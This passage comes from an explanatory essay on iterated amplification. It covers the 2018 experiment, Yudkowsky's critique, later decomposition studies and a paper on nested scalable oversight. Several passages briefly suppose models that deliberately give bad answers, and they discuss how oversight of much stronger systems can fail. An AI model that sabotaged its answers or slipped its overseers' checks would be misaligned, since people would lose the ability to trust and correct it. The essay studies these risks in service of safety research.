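Christiano and colleagues also point out that human organizations often do far better than individuals despite these difficulties. But people in an organization can spend years learning a subject and can talk through a problem until they understand it, while a copy of X gets one question and returns one answer. Only experiments with people could show whether they can divide hard thinking into pieces that small. The research organization Ought ran several, including one on programming puzzles that it lists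 in *Factored Cognition*.

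## How the Alignment Forum weighed the result, and what later experiments added

Early readers praised the paper more for explaining iterated amplification than for its results. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, called it his new favorite explanation because it makes a short, clear case for using amplification to produce a training signal. He summarized the experiments but drew no conclusion from them about harder tasks. He also warned that the paper leaves out much of Christiano's thinking, since it covers only one way to train a model under an overseer smarter and better informed than the model.

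Much of what the 2018 experiment leaves untested concerns safety, including three of Christiano's goals. He wanted models to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave people in control and do not deceive them. He also wanted the overseer to be able to find out why a model acts as it does, and he wanted ways to search for rare inputs that would make it behave badly.

Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who assesses AI safety organizations for potential donors, called the paper "excellent" and "clearly a very important paper". Larks would have liked an example with a person in the loop and wondered why the model does not train on the subtasks. The model does in effect train on them, because the program's mix of questions includes the subquestions.

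Christiano's repost of the abstract drew a single comment, the question about the number of training examples. In July 2019 Evans and colleagues wrote that no other paper had implemented the method, although AlphaZero came close. They also knew of no published research on amplification in natural language, which they thought a safety application would probably need. They outlined three projects to extend the experiment and invited others to take them up, since they were not working on them. The project on school mathematics would start with an algorithm that splits the problems and later use splits written by people. They expected those people to need training, because the usual way of solving a problem is unlikely to be the most useful way to split it.

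Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes iterated amplification but doesn't discuss the experiment, though it mentions tests of debate on images and on question answering. This is only weak evidence of what Shah thought of the result, since the review mostly leaves out papers whose main contribution is quantitative. The review leaves open whether a large tree of people, each with limited time, could do any task. Skeptics think some tasks require one person to hold a lot in mind, or depend on insights that nobody can explain. The review's answer is that people in the tree can use a heuristic just because it works, even if it began as someone else's unexplained insight.

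Christiano and colleagues were also cautious about their result. They wrote that the real test would be later work without the simplifications, on complex tasks that no other training method can handle.

### Yudkowsky's objections

The most detailed criticism predates the paper. In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his doubts about Christiano's approach, and Christiano replied point by point.

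Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared such a system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows only English follows rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. He pointed out that the person inside cannot express their own taste in food when the room orders at a restaurant, because they don't understand what the room is saying. Similarly, if many people each do a small part of a task that none of them understands, their good intentions may not affect the result.

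Christiano replied that he did not assume a system built from aligned agents would itself be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimizes for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no such optimization, then combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing any. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimization together, and that amplification works only if it can improve capability without such optimization.

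H in the 2018 experiment is in a similar position to the person in the room. It halves a power or compares two distances without receiving the whole permutation or graph, and the system still learns to give correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues wrote H's rules and knew exactly what following them would produce. Yudkowsky worried about tasks that nobody involved understands that well.

Yudkowsky also doubted that short periods of work could add up to deep understanding. He imagined agents that each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how a series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, without blindly running a program that did the understanding for them. Christiano suggested settling the matter by experiment, though not with this example, because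 inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He first wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Each of the paper's five tasks can be done with a fixed rule, and H never needs a new concept, so Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect failure on them. The paper's point that copies of X can work one after another does not answer him either, because the agents in his example already run in sequence. He asks how they could build up an understanding that none of them has time to develop.

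Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described a similar difficulty in talks that spring. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually built up concepts and heuristics by solving the earlier problems. He said it was not entirely clear to him how people who each have 15 minutes could put that understanding into writing for one another, as they would need to.

The experiment has more bearing on another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a network plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then runs for another 200 steps, and so on. Yudkowsky argued that this fails if the original network cannot keep improving by running longer, because nothing outside the loop measures whether it is getting better at Go. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting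 a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

On the five tasks, the model learned to give the right answers without any outside measure of success, which is evidence that the loop can work when H's rules determine the correct answer. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a person's way of splitting questions would lead to good answers, but the experiment assumes a good way of splitting them.

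Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed more about imitation. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he thought exact imitation would take a model much more capable than the person, just as someone imitating a pocket calculator needs the calculator's abilities as well as their own. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on exact imitation. He was instead counting on an overseer that could detect harmful side effects and on ways to find situations where a model was likely to fail. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

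The amount of computation required was another concern. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the scheme that trained a million predictors and compared them to filter out any that deliberately gave bad answers. Christiano had since grown pessimistic about that technique. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the approach fail. In the 2018 experiment, amplification only about doubled the computation per question, but the experiment had no protection against models that deliberately give bad answers.

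### Adding errors to the original program

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, used the 2018 program to study what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. Christiano funded the work. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn set out a plan to convert the program from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail some of the time, and measure how often the whole system failed.

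He wanted to know whether amplification needs a separate safeguard called reliability amplification. In one form of it, several copies of a model each answer the same subquestion, and the system takes the majority answer. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, but the process takes three times as much work. If ordinary training already made the system more reliable, this extra work might be unnecessary.

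Christiano and Shlegeris had released their code with a warning not to expect it to run. Möhn and William Saunders, one of Evans's co-authors, got it working, and Saunders added a task on logical satisfiability. Möhn's cut-down version could learn small permutation-powering problems almost perfectly in about 4,000 steps, which took around 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor.

Möhn tried the errors first, while the program still used supervised learning. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, his report on this stage, X became more reliable than the amplified system, though it had been less reliable in the original experiment. This may be because Möhn added failures to the overseer, whereas many of the original system's errors came from X itself. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes.

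Möhn never finished the reinforcement-learning version, which would have been closer to how Christiano expected people to use the method. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (March 2020), he explains that his results were not strong enough to persuade Christiano to extend his nine months of funding, and that two other funds had turned him down.

### People and language models in the role of H

Other experiments replaced the hand-written H with people or language models, but they left out other parts of the 2018 loop.

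Ought (2020) studied whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them judges only one step. It prepared short arguments about movie reviews and arranged them as trees of claims. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they saw only the main claim, but they did better when they also saw one or two levels of supporting claims. Ought concluded that the method can detect some invalid arguments, though it warned that the experiment had methodological limitations. Ought had already split up the arguments, so the experiment did not show whether participants could do this themselves. It also involved no machine learning, and therefore no distillation.

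In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize books. According to *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), the model summarizes short sections, then summarizes those summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. OpenAI trained it to imitate examples and also used a reward model, which learns to predict human judgments. This is closer to Christiano's intended use than the 2018 experiment, because it involves ordinary language and human feedback on a task that is slow for a person to check. But splitting a text into sections is much simpler than deciding which questions to ask about a transit system. The system also still works through the sections to produce each summary, so it has a form of amplification but does not distill the whole process into a single pass.

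Reppert and colleagues at Ought had language models answer questions about scientific papers. A developer wrote a program that split each question into steps, then ran it on papers with known answers, found the steps that failed and changed them. The baseline picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that alone.

| Question | Baseline accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
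| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| What were the groups in each trial? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, though some of the tests were small, such as the one on describing placebos, which used only 20 trials. The results show that splitting a task into steps written by a person can help a language model with real questions, which the 2018 experiment could not show. But most of the improvement came from helping the model use long documents, and less from dividing up difficult reasoning.

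In the placebo task, for example, the developers first copied their own reasoning in a program that identified the groups in a trial, described each one and checked whether any had received a placebo. These steps added almost nothing to the final accuracy. The gain came from asking the model about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the same question, although it was much worse at describing the placebo.

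Extra steps sometimes made the answers worse. In one version, the model selected relevant paragraphs, then reviewed the selection and removed what it did not need. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% on trial groups and from 61% to 54% on adherence to the treatment. Amplification requires that splitting a question help at least a little. Reppert and colleagues could discard changes that made things worse because they always had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human scale.

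Combining the answers can go wrong too. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a language model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. The model made this error less often when it wrote out its reasoning, and less often still when it asked and answered follow-up questions. In the 2018 experiment, H's program always combined correct subanswers correctly. A language model in H's place would need to learn to do so reliably.

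*Iterated Decomposition* also has no distillation loop. "Iterated" refers to the developer's repeated changes to the program, and the finished system still makes all its separate calls to the model. STaR, a method Reppert and colleagues also describe, does train a model on its own reasoning, but it keeps only reasoning that leads to a correct answer and so depends on ground truth.

The 2025 arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues use data more as amplification does, since the models learned harder problems from their own answers, with no ground truth for those problems and no external reward. But the experiments had no H to build the harder answers out of easier ones.

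*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the main proposals for controlling advanced AI and studies a related arrangement called nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which can then oversee one that is stronger still. In the paper's numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, and the success rate falls further for stronger systems. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. These figures show that adding levels of oversight may not be enough to control a much stronger system, though they do not measure X's reliability under amplification.

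### Christiano's later position

Christiano continued to support iterated amplification after the experiment, though he preferred a different form of distillation from the paper's. In comments on a summary of his agenda, published in 2020, he said he would rather train a model to maximize the overseer's approval. The overseer would be a team of people and AI systems, because a person alone could not understand what the model was doing.

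He still thought amplification should run alongside ordinary training and take no longer. He hoped people would use it every time they trained a system with deep learning, and that the resulting models would be competitive with the best ones trained in other ways. He also clarified that the method was meant to stop a model from intentionally doing something catastrophic, and that a model trying to help could still cause a catastrophe by mistake.
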